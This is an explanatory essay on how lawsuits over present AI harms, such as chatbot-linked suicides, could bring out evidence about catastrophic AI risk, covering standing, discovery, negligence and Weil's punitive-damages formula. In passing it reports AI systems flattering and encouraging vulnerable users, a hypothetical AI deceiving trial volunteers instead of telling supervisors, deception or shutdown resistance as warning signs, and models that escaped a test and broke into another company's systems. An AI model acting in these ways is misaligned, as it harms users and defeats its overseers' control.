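# Using Lawsuits over Present-Day AI Harms to Bring Out Evidence of Catastrophic Risk

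## How a lawsuit over a present injury can produce evidence about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable systems hold most of the evidence about this risk. They test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network, decide which results are good enough to release the model, and choose how much to publish. A civil lawsuit is one of the few ways a private person can force a company to disclose such records. But the person who sues, the plaintiff, needs a grievance that courts will hear, and a catastrophe that has not happened rarely qualifies.

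Courts can remedy present injuries such as deaths, frauds and computer intrusions. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes American regulation of AI development before release as "anemic". That leaves most of the regulating for now to tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose AI models, including several from families who blame a chatbot for a suicide. A bridging suit is a lawsuit over an injury a court can remedy now that someone brings or uses partly to bring out evidence about catastrophic risk. The idea depends on an overlap inside AI companies, where the people, tests and meetings that deal with a small danger may also deal with a very large one.

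### Standing, and why general danger is hard to sue over

Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", so they can hear a claim only from a plaintiff who has standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. The plaintiff must show that the injury is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. A justiciable injury is one concrete enough, and traceable enough to the defendant, for a court to rule on.

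Claims about catastrophic risk usually fail because the plaintiffs cannot show that the harm is "imminent". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, human rights groups and media organizations challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared that it would pick up their own calls to clients and sources. The justices found no standing, by five votes to four, because five things would all have to happen first: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law and not one of its other surveillance powers, get approval from a special court, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs had also spent money on travel to avoid the telephone,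 but the majority held that plaintiffs cannot manufacture standing by paying for precautions against a hypothetical harm. It also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs should have standing because otherwise perhaps nobody could sue.

A claim that an AI model may one day help a terrorist build a biological weapon depends on a similar chain of events. Someone must want to build the weapon and choose this model. The model must provide help that the person could not easily get elsewhere, the attempt must succeed, and the plaintiff must be among the victims. The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead of near certainty. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought this was the real rule. He asked whether a court would turn away homeowners below a badly built dam because the risk of flood was 60 percent rather than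 90. Even his test, a reasonable or high probability, fits catastrophic risk poorly, because the usual argument for worrying about a catastrophe relies on multiplying a modest probability by an enormous loss, and neither opinion treats the size of a loss as a substitute for its likelihood.

The rule is even stricter for plaintiffs seeking money damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) considered 8,185 people whose credit bureau files carried a misleading alert marking them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The bureau had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Court held that those people could sue. The other 6,332 could not show that any business had seen the alert, so the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm. It compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless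 driver and arrives safely, and so has nothing to sue over despite the risk. A risk of future harm can support an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, if the harm is imminent and substantial enough. The risk alone cannot support damages. The Court left open whether present distress at knowing of a risk might count as an injury.

*TransUnion* also restates the rule that a plaintiff needs standing separately for each claim and each remedy. In a bridging suit, a family's sound claim for damages over a death does not give the family standing to seek an order about biological weapons. The case can produce evidence on that subject only as a by-product of the claim about the death.

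In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer and AI safety advocate, filed a federal suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safeguards it had itself endorsed, including its earlier promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt describes suing after two years of failed attempts to get safety legislation through the state legislature. The suit alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not reach "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product.

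Hunt lost the first round of *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the complaint described only possible harms, italicizing the verbs in its claims that professional jobs "*could*" face disruption and AI systems "*may*" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The court also found that these harms would affect Hunt no differently from anyone else in the state, and that expertise in AI safety was no substitute for a personal stake. It reasoned that an order against OpenAI alone would do little, since other companies could still offer comparable systems in Hawaii. The judge quoted a California colleague who had told the plaintiffs in an earlier suit over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but the court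 did not have to decide whether the warnings were right.

The court allowed Hunt to amend most of his claims. He then filed an amended complaint and a new request to halt the use of AI in the state (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). Within a week, OpenAI had opposed the request on the same ground as before, that potential future harms are not an injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025).

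Courts will sometimes act on a future danger if it is narrow enough. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a San Francisco case in which a woman said she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing. She could name the man she feared and point to what he had allegedly already done, and an order to one company could plausibly help.

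The San Francisco judge sits in a state court, and Article III does not bind state courts, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Suh and Smith (2022), in *Standing Requirements in California Law*, explain that California's constitution has no equivalent rule, so its courts are open to some people without an injury that federal law would recognize. Bennett (2021) points to a fifty-state survey that found many states with no requirement of concrete injury. However, state courts often borrow the federal doctrines anyway, as the Federalist Society's *Standing Doctrine and Original Meaning at the Alabama Supreme Court* (2024) observes. Even when a plaintiff has standing, a negligence claim still requires harm that somebody has actually suffered.

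State attorneys general sue in the state's name to enforce its laws, so they generally do not need to show a personal injury. They need facts that fit the law they invoke, such as a deceptive statement to consumers. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opened such a case in state court against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. An attorney general can put a company's conduct toward a whole population at issue, which a single family usually cannot.

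### The course of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states the facts, the legal claims and the remedy sought. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case based on the complaint alone. The defendant may argue that the plaintiff lacks standing, or that the facts in the complaint, even if true, give the plaintiff no right to a remedy. The Hawaii court ruled against Hunt at this stage in September 2025, and the timing explains why a suit over general danger seldom reveals anything new. At this stage, the plaintiff can use only information they already have, which in practice means public statements, leaks and the accounts of former employees.

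If the case survives, the judge usually sets a schedule for discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Internal records first leave the company at this stage. Either side can resist these demands, and the U.S. federal courts' guide to civil cases notes that the parties often file motions over whether one of them is entitled to certain information.

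During or after discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling on some or all of the case without a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Clapper* that a plaintiff at this stage can no longer rely on allegations and must offer "specific facts" by sworn statement or other evidence. Lawyers therefore attach their best documents to their briefs, and the documents enter the court's file. An internal email can become public this way even if the case never reaches a jury.

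At trial, a jury, or a judge sitting alone, hears the witnesses and decides the facts. The judge applies the rules of evidence to determine what the jury may hear, as the U.S. Courts also explain. Very few cases reach trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*. The parties can settle at any point, even before anyone files a complaint, by agreeing to end the dispute, often in return for payment. Judges encourage settlement.

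### Four tests for the evidence

A document about catastrophic risk has to pass four tests on its way out of the company:

1. Relevance. The claim over the present injury must make the document matter. The judge will ask what the plaintiff has to prove and whether this paper helps to prove or disprove it.
2. Access. The plaintiff must actually obtain it, over objections that the request costs more than the case warrants or that the law protects the document from disclosure.
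3. Admission. The judge must allow the jury to see it.
4. Publicity. People outside the case must be able to read it or hear about it.

Gaining access to a document does not guarantee that it will be admitted at trial or made public. A plaintiff's lawyers may hold an alarming document for years with no right to tell anyone about it, because it is under a protective order, which is a court order restricting who may see or use material from discovery. If the judge then excludes the document from the trial, or the parties settle, it may stay confidential. However, a document that the judge keeps from the jury may already be public as an attachment to a motion. Because a document must pass all four tests, its overall chance can be low even if it is likely to pass each one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a document has a 75% chance of passing each test, given that it has passed the ones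 before. Its chance of passing all four is then about 32% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.32).

In a hypothetical case, a nineteen-year-old dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. His family sues the developer for negligence, alleging that it knew the model tended to encourage despairing users and released it anyway. Their lawyers request the results of the developer's biological-misuse tests, which measured whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and the minutes of the meeting at which executives approved the release. The minutes record that the self-harm tests were half finished, that the biological tests had another week to run, and that the executives chose to launch without waiting for the results because a competitor was about to release its own model.

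The minutes are far more relevant to the family's case than the biological test results. The young man's death had nothing to do with pathogens, and a bad score on the biological tests would not show a jury how the model talked to him. The family's best argument for obtaining the results is that a developer that spent months testing for pathogen risks knew how to test a model properly and chose not to do so for self-harm. This is a respectable argument, but it makes only the amount of effort relevant, and a one-page summary of staff and budgets would show that without the results. The minutes are directly relevant because they record what the developer knew and what it could reasonably have done instead, both of which the family must show to prove negligence.

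The minutes are also easier to obtain than the test results. The developer can argue that the test results are irrelevant, that searching for them is out of proportion to the case, and that details about pathogens should not be stored on several law firms' computers. These arguments are weak against a request for four pages of minutes. The developer is more likely to claim privilege, the right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers for legal advice. If the company's lawyer gave advice at the meeting, that might justify blacking out the advice, but hardly the rest. The developer may also try to black out the line about the biological tests as irrelevant to a suicide, and that line is the most important one to obtain for anyone who hopes to use the case as a bridging suit.

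Suppose the family somehow wins both requests. At trial, the minutes are strong knowledge evidence, meaning proof that the defendant knew or had been warned of the danger that caused the injury. The jury will very probably see the passage on self-harm, and might see the line about the biological tests. The developer will object that this line would distract jurors from the young man's case by making them think about plagues. The family will answer that it shows the same executives, at the same meeting, deciding to launch before their safety tests were done. A judge could rule either way. A judge is much less likely to admit the full biological results, which would take days of expert testimony to explain and would still not bear on the death.

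If anyone filed the biological results with the court, the developer would have a good argument for sealing them, which would keep them out of the public record, because the details might help someone do harm. The four pages of minutes would not help anyone make a pathogen, and reporters could print them once a lawyer read them aloud in open court. But a settlement the week before trial could still keep the minutes in the lawyers' files, however well they met the tests other than publicity.

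Even at their best, the minutes would show the public only that the developer released a model before it had finished testing for biological misuse, and why. The public would need the test results to learn how dangerous the model was.

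## The case for using present-day injury suits

Supporters of bridging suits assume that nobody outside the company has probably read the minutes in that hypothetical suicide case. The minutes would matter much less if a government inspector had already read them. The supporters' case comes from several writers, many of whom were not thinking about AI catastrophes. One wrote about risky products and another about statutes that private plaintiffs enforce, while the advocates behind the chatbot suits talk mainly about users' mental health. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, draws the most direct link between small injuries and catastrophe. He has designed a rule that would make defendants in small AI cases pay for very large AI risks.

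### What litigation can uncover

In *When All Else Fails*, Wendy Wagner (2006) argues that when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product's safety, courts do at least as well as regulators at keeping dangerous products in check, contrary to what lawyers and the public mostly assume. Regulators then have little to act on, but an injured person's lawyer can demand the files. Wagner writes that tort suits are sometimes the only way to encourage safety in such settings, and that without them people might still be using products they now know to be exceedingly dangerous.

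AI developers only partly fit Wagner's description, because they publish a good deal about what their models can do. As Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could. Developers say much less about how they decided to release a model anyway, who objected, and which tests they cut short. A lawsuit is therefore likely to reveal more about a company's decisions than about its models' abilities.

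In *Discovery as Regulation*, Diego Zambrano compares discovery with the subpoena power of agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can demand a company's records during an investigation. Congress often relies on private plaintiffs to enforce its statutes, such as those on employment, antitrust and civil rights, and Zambrano argues that these plaintiffs need comparable tools. In one of his examples, Disney shareholders claimed that the company had corruptly awarded $140 million to a departing executive. Discovery produced 9,000 pages of transcripts, along with business records and private correspondence, and the court then found no liability. Disney's board and several of its competitors still reformed their governance because of the documents, which also informed new SEC regulations. By the same reasoning, a bridging suit could produce useful information even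 if the plaintiff lost.

Judges usually compare the expense of discovery with what is at stake between the parties. Zambrano would instead have them compare it with the expense of an agency investigation, and count the benefits to the whole industry. That would help a family asking for launch records, since an agency investigating the same launch would probably demand at least as much. He also cites studies finding that discovery typically costs defendants about 3 percent of the amount in dispute, and that fewer than 5 percent of federal cases have high discovery costs. But a suit against an AI developer could easily be one of them, because high costs are concentrated in complex litigation.

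A more serious gap is that Zambrano limits his theory to statutes, because its legitimacy comes from Congress's decision to rely on private plaintiffs. Most of the families suing over chatbots rely at least partly on tort law, which is largely judge-made state law. Zambrano says that discovery in mass tort cases has similar effects but needs a separate theory. A legislature can narrow the gap by creating a statutory right to sue, as California's did for certain injuries from companion chatbots.

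Documents from a lawsuit change little if nobody reads them, and Roy Shapira's *Law and Reputation* studies how they reach the public. He argues that while a court decides whether to impose a penalty, the case produces a record of what top managers knew, when they knew it, and whether they could have stopped the harm. Shapira interviewed forty investigative reporters and analyzed twenty years of prizewinning investigations. In a summary of the book, he reports that legal sources were the key source for most of the Pulitzer-winning projects. Legal sources include regulators' reports as well as court documents, so the finding is not about lawsuits alone.

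In Shapira's account, bad news hurts a company only if it comes out, spreads widely, seems credible, and points to a deep-seated flaw likely to cause trouble again. The last condition matters most for catastrophic risk. An email showing that one engineer missed one bug would probably not meet it, but proof that executives habitually release models before testers finish might. Shapira does not think this process is accurate, because markets overreact to some scandals and ignore others, and a company can lose in court yet recover its reputation because the judge blamed a single manager.

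Regulators can also learn from news coverage of lawsuits. Shapira gives the example of neighbors whose suit against a polluting plant reveals how the company got around environmental rules without the regulator noticing. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations played a direct part in starting car recalls.

Something similar may have happened with AI in 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The following month, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the attorneys general of Delaware and California cited his case in a letter to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The Center, an advocacy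 group that advised the family's lawyers, presents these events as early effects of the suit. It is not neutral, and other families had already sued a different chatbot company. Still, an FTC commissioner opened his statement on the orders with Adam's story, so the agency clearly had the case in mind. The orders concerned children, as the lawsuit did, and did not cover catastrophic risk.

### One launch decision behind several kinds of harm

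Supporters must also claim that the same decisions lie behind both the risk of a suicide and the risk of a pathogen. The people running the chatbot suits come close to saying this. The Center for Humane Technology blames the harms on companies neglecting safety as they race for market dominance. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Sam Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

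The family's complaint is more specific. As Ramakrishnan summarizes it, the Raines allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Several other plaintiffs suing OpenAI make similar allegations. In a case over a man who killed his mother, the plaintiff also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short.

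If these allegations are true, lawyers proving a case about one death would also collect evidence about how the company manages catastrophic risk, even without asking for any pathogen tests. A general-purpose model usually has one main launch date. When executives bring it forward, testers have less time to look for each danger the model might pose, unless someone protects the time for a particular test. In a negligence case, the family can argue that a reasonable developer would have waited. To support that argument, their lawyers need the calendar, the staffing plan, the objections and the final approval, and those records cover the whole model.

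This is the best argument for bridging suits that needs no change in the law, but it applies only to evidence about how the company runs its launches. The Center for Humane Technology also blames ChatGPT's design because it flattered Adam, remembered what he had said, behaved like a person, and kept prompting him to continue. Such features might explain why a troubled teenager kept talking to a chatbot, but they are almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A company that is careless about flattery could still be strict about biological risks.

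The people bringing these cases do not present them as suits about catastrophe. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* describes the suits the Center has helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google as concerned with "psychosocial harms". The Center's account of the Raine case does not mention catastrophic risk, and it uses "systemic" to mean that the problem runs across the industry's chatbots. The step from a rushed launch to catastrophic risk is an inference, which would be strong if discovery showed that the biological and self-harm tests shared a shortened schedule, and weak if the company had held the launch until the biological tests were complete.

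### Negligence and written safety promises

Launch records matter to a court only if the case depends on how careful the company was, as it does in negligence law. Many legal scholars have argued that AI needs different rules, such as strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers already, because it covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others. It is unclear whether product liability rules apply, since no state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product. Negligence can also cover conduct that is central to worries about catastrophic risk but would be hard to cover under product liability rules, such as using a risky model only inside the company or failing to protect a model from theft.

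Negligence law generally offers little remedy for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent might have no negligence claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap. Until they do, a bridging suit in negligence will usually have to involve a death, a physical injury or damaged property.

Ramakrishnan draws on work by Assaf Jacob and Shapira, who argue that negligence suits uncover more information than strict liability suits. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has reason to investigate the company's precautions, internal debates and trade-offs. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to prove that the product caused the injury, and so doesn't need to examine the company's conduct in this way.

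Ramakrishnan's own proposed reform, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would bring out less of that information. A plaintiff could get to a jury just by showing that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a suicide, and would no longer need to find the minutes. Ramakrishnan accepts this loss, partly because he thinks it wrong to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also expects plaintiffs to keep digging, since proof of especially bad conduct can increase the damages. The families made their allegations about GPT-4o's launch without waiting for a court to demand such proof, which supports his expectation.

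One version of the doctrine would define a malfunction as behavior that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. Developers now write down many of these intentions in public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. If courts adopted this version, they could use a company's own document as the standard for deciding whether its model had malfunctioned.

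*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about safety procedures. It argues that voluntary standards can have legal force, and focuses on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Courts often look to customs and standards to decide what reasonable care requires, but they are not bound by an industry's habits. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

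The tugboat case only partly supports the argument. It shows that a court can demand more care than an industry usually takes, so a developer cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that its competitors also rush their tests. It does not show that breaking a voluntary promise is negligent. A written promise is still useful evidence, because it suggests that the company had recognized a danger and thought a particular precaution was practical. Tamlyn Hunt sued OpenAI to make it keep its safety promises, and lost the first round for lack of an injury. A family suing over a death would have an injury, and could offer similar promises as evidence of what careful conduct looks like.

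Some of these documents are no longer voluntary. California and New York now require frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, to disclose how they guard against certain dangerous misuses. Ramakrishnan quotes the California legislature's finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which a plaintiff would want to cite in court. But the promise a plaintiff relies on must be relevant to the injury. The suicide victim's family could use a developer's promise to finish all its safety tests before launch, but a promise about pathogen tests alone would help them very little.

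Kierans and colleagues think careful companies should welcome this because thorough records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They want the federal framework to require developers to document what trade-offs they make between risks and why. Plaintiffs in a bridging suit would look for those records. Ramakrishnan, who is more guarded, defends negligence as the best foundation for tort law in this area but thinks it cannot replace government or independent experts who check on developers before anyone gets hurt.

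### Making a small case pay for a large risk

Weil would change the law so that the jury in an injury case had to decide how large the catastrophic risk was. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to be compensated, because there may be no working courts afterwards or the company may run out of money. In Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster got even worse.

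Weil's remedy uses punitive damages, money awarded on top of compensation for the injury. Courts usually award them to punish especially bad conduct, but Weil would use them to charge a company for the disaster it risked, while it can still pay. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he calls this "pulling forward" the liability for a risk the company took that did not come true.

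Suppose a developer lets an AI agent act with very little supervision, creating a 1 percent chance of a $1 million injury that a court could compensate and a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss that nobody could collect. The expected cost is $10,000 for the injury and $1 million for the disaster. Under ordinary damages, the developer would expect to pay only the $10,000, about 1 percent of the harm it should expect to cause. It would therefore have no financial reason to buy a $50,000 safeguard that removed both risks.

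To correct this, the developer's expected punitive damages must equal the $1 million it escapes paying for the disaster. It will face a claim only if the injury occurs, which has a 1 percent chance, so punitive damages must be $100 million per injury. The total bill after an injury is then $101 million, and its expected cost is $1.01 million, the same as the whole expected harm. The developer then has a strong financial reason to buy the $50,000 safeguard.

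Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected harm too large to compensate, here $1 million.
- CP is that plaintiff's own compensation, here $1 million.
- CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause, here $10,000.
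- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If they halve both, it is 1. If they halve the injury risk but cut the disaster risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

With only one kind of injury, EP and EA are equal and cancel out, which leaves $1 million × 100 = $100 million.

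The last fraction starts to matter when a system causes different kinds of injury. Weil imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a risky drug trial and deceives or coerces them into joining instead of telling its supervisors about the problem. Suppose that this and an arithmetic error by the same system each have a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million injury. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent a disaster, so the drug-trial injury might get an EP of 0.9. Better arithmetic would do little, so the other injury might get 0.1. The average is 0.5, and CT is now $20,000. The deceived volunteer would get $90 million in punitive damages and the victim of the arithmetic error $10 million. Because each injury has a 1 percent chance of occurring, the developer still expects to pay $1 million in total, but it now has much more reason to prevent deception than arithmetic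 errors.

Weil's post is ambiguous about CT, which it defines as expected harm but later suggests estimating from the harm the system has actually done. If the single injury in the first example occurred, using actual harm would set CT at $1 million and reduce the punitive damages from $100 million to $1 million. The developer would owe $2 million in total instead of $101 million, about a fiftieth of what it should, so for rare injuries only the original definition does what Weil wants. The difference largely disappears for a widely used system. If the developer took the same gamble 10,000 times, it could expect about a hundred injuries. Actual and expected harm would then both be about $100 million, and either method would give punitive damages of about $100 million per injury.

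Rare injuries cause a second difficulty. In the AXRP interview, Weil mentions a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which works out to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American regulators use, N is $1 billion. If the only compensable injury were a $1 million loss with a 1 percent chance of happening, a company that caused it would owe $100 billion under the formula. Weil believes that the most liability insurance a company can buy is around $10 billion, so the punitive award might be impossible to collect. His scheme works best when a dangerous system causes enough small injuries to spread the punitive damages across many cases.

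The most important term for a bridging suit is N. Weil defines it as the estimate a reasonable person would have made before the injury, using the information the developer had or should have had. Outside evaluators could estimate the chance that a system was capable of causing a particular disaster, and the chance that it would do so if capable. If each was one in a thousand, the combined chance would be one in a million. Evaluators could also look for warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He thinks the legal system can tolerate considerable error by juries, as long as their estimates are not consistently too high or too low.

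In the earlier hypothetical case, the nineteen-year-old's family would now struggle to obtain the biological test results. Under Weil's rule, those results would bear directly on the amount of the verdict, so the family's lawyers would have a straightforward reason to ask for them. Whether they got far would depend on EP. If the best way to prevent the death was a filter for conversations about suicide, that filter would have done nothing about pathogens, and the developer could argue that damages for that risk did not belong in this case. If the best way was to delay the launch until all the tests were finished, the same precaution would have reduced both dangers, and the jury would have to estimate how far the two shared a cause.

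None of this is current law. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation, which makes an award of a hundred times the injury hard to defend. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that small harms that track large risks may be hard to find, and that punitive damages would send companies a "very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix. Weil was still presenting the idea at Harvard College (2026) that February, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

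Ramakrishnan sees the same bankruptcy problem but prefers negligence as the solution. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the smaller risk, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the smaller risk might save the company by persuading a jury that it had been careful. Weil's formula would also distinguish the two choices, because N would be $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second, but negligence has the advantage of already being law.

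Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how much to rely on tort law. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had described it as mainly a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. He explained on AXRP that liability does not require the government to know how to make an AI system safe. It puts that burden on the companies, which have most of the expertise, and gives them a reason to delay a launch if they are unsure.

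*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes instead that the government insure developers against the largest losses and charge them according to the risk they pose. The paper argues that these charges, if set accurately, would send a clearer signal than Weil's punitive damages and produce less litigation. Less litigation is a drawback for anyone who values lawsuits as a source of documents, unless the insurer demands the same records before it sets a price.

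## The case against relying on them

A skeptic can accept what Wagner and Shapira report about the power of discovery and still doubt that a lawsuit over a suicide would reveal much about pathogens.

### Why courts keep cases narrow

Fairness requires that a defendant know which dispute it has to answer. A developer sued over a suicide prepares to defend how its model talked to one young man. If the family's lawyers could also put the biological tests before the jury, the developer would have to defend those too, or risk having frightened jurors award damages for a plague that never happened. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, partly because the company has no chance to defend itself against those people's claims. Jurors may still consider harm to others when they judge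 how blameworthy the conduct was. The ruling poses a difficulty for Weil's formula, which would charge a company in one family's case for a danger to everyone else.

Narrow cases also protect plaintiffs. A developer with an excellent record on biological safety might want to present it to the jury at length, and the family could fairly object that none of that work helped their son.

Separation of powers is another reason not to rely on these suits. The decision about how much catastrophic risk to accept in return for AI's benefits affects nearly everyone, and almost none of those people are in the courtroom. A legislature can hear from them, commission studies, and amend its law the next year if it got the balance wrong, while a judge mostly has to work with what two sides choose to present about one set of events. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason for strict standing rules in *Clapper*,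 saying they keep courts from usurping the powers of the elected branches. A bridging suit invites the suspicion that the plaintiff is getting around those rules by using a claim the court must hear to investigate one it would have dismissed. Judges have already had to guard against this in an AI case, Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman and OpenAI.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, extends the argument from evidence to governance in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has since joined OpenAI. Ball accepts that tort law already applies to AI developers to some degree, and he thinks it suits many uses of AI. But he objects to letting it set the standards for developing frontier models, because judges and randomly chosen jurors with no expertise would write the first standards,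 and the subject of each ruling would depend on which accident reached court. Since most tort cases settle or are dismissed, few would produce findings of fact or a precedent. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part in the injury. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months during its competition with China.

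AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* adds that social norms around AI are still forming. This matters particularly for negligence claims, because jurors with no settled idea of how a careful developer behaves have little to judge the defendant's conduct against.

Ball is mainly worried about negligence suits over what customers do with a model. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a telephone, and he expects AI to become a similar platform, with so many possible misuses that its maker could foresee almost any of them. He imagines a person who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether that person should be liable for everything anyone ever does with the water.

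The Raine suit differs because the user was the person who died. In *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called it "the tort system working as designed" and wrote that he had not had such cases in mind. He pointed out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's main AI safety bills mentioned one of the suit's main issues, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Ball also conceded in his 2025 paper that OpenAI probably should face liability if one of its models escaped a test and began defrauding strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems.

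Ball worries about AI's versatility, but Ramakrishnan argues that a general, flexible standard such as reasonable care is well suited to a technology that can do so many things. On the separation of powers, a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell cites Stephen Burbank, who, like Zambrano, stresses that Congress chose to rely on private suits. State legislatures can change tort law by statute, so a family that brings a negligence claim is hardly usurping anyone's power either.

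These replies support the family's right to bring its claim, but the skeptics are correct that the family is not entitled to documents irrelevant to that claim.

### Whether one failure predicts another

The launch minutes matter to people worried about catastrophe only if carelessness about one danger is a sign of carelessness about another, which it may not be. A model can learn to flatter a distressed user because its developer trained it to give answers that people like. A model can help build a weapon only if it has expert knowledge of biology or chemistry and its safeguards fail to keep that knowledge from the wrong user. A developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

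Ball's essay gives a reason to expect a developer's handling of present-day harms to differ from its handling of catastrophic risk. In August 2025 he judged that researchers had better methods for measuring and reducing bioweapon risk than for deciding how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager, because almost none of the money spent on AI safety research and advocacy had gone to the second problem. If he was right, a suicide case brings out evidence about the area where a developer is weakest, and anyone who generalized from the trial would overestimate the biological risk. People could also underestimate that risk, because after a wave of suicide cases a company might spend heavily on mental health safeguards and look careful in court while neglecting bioweapon risk.

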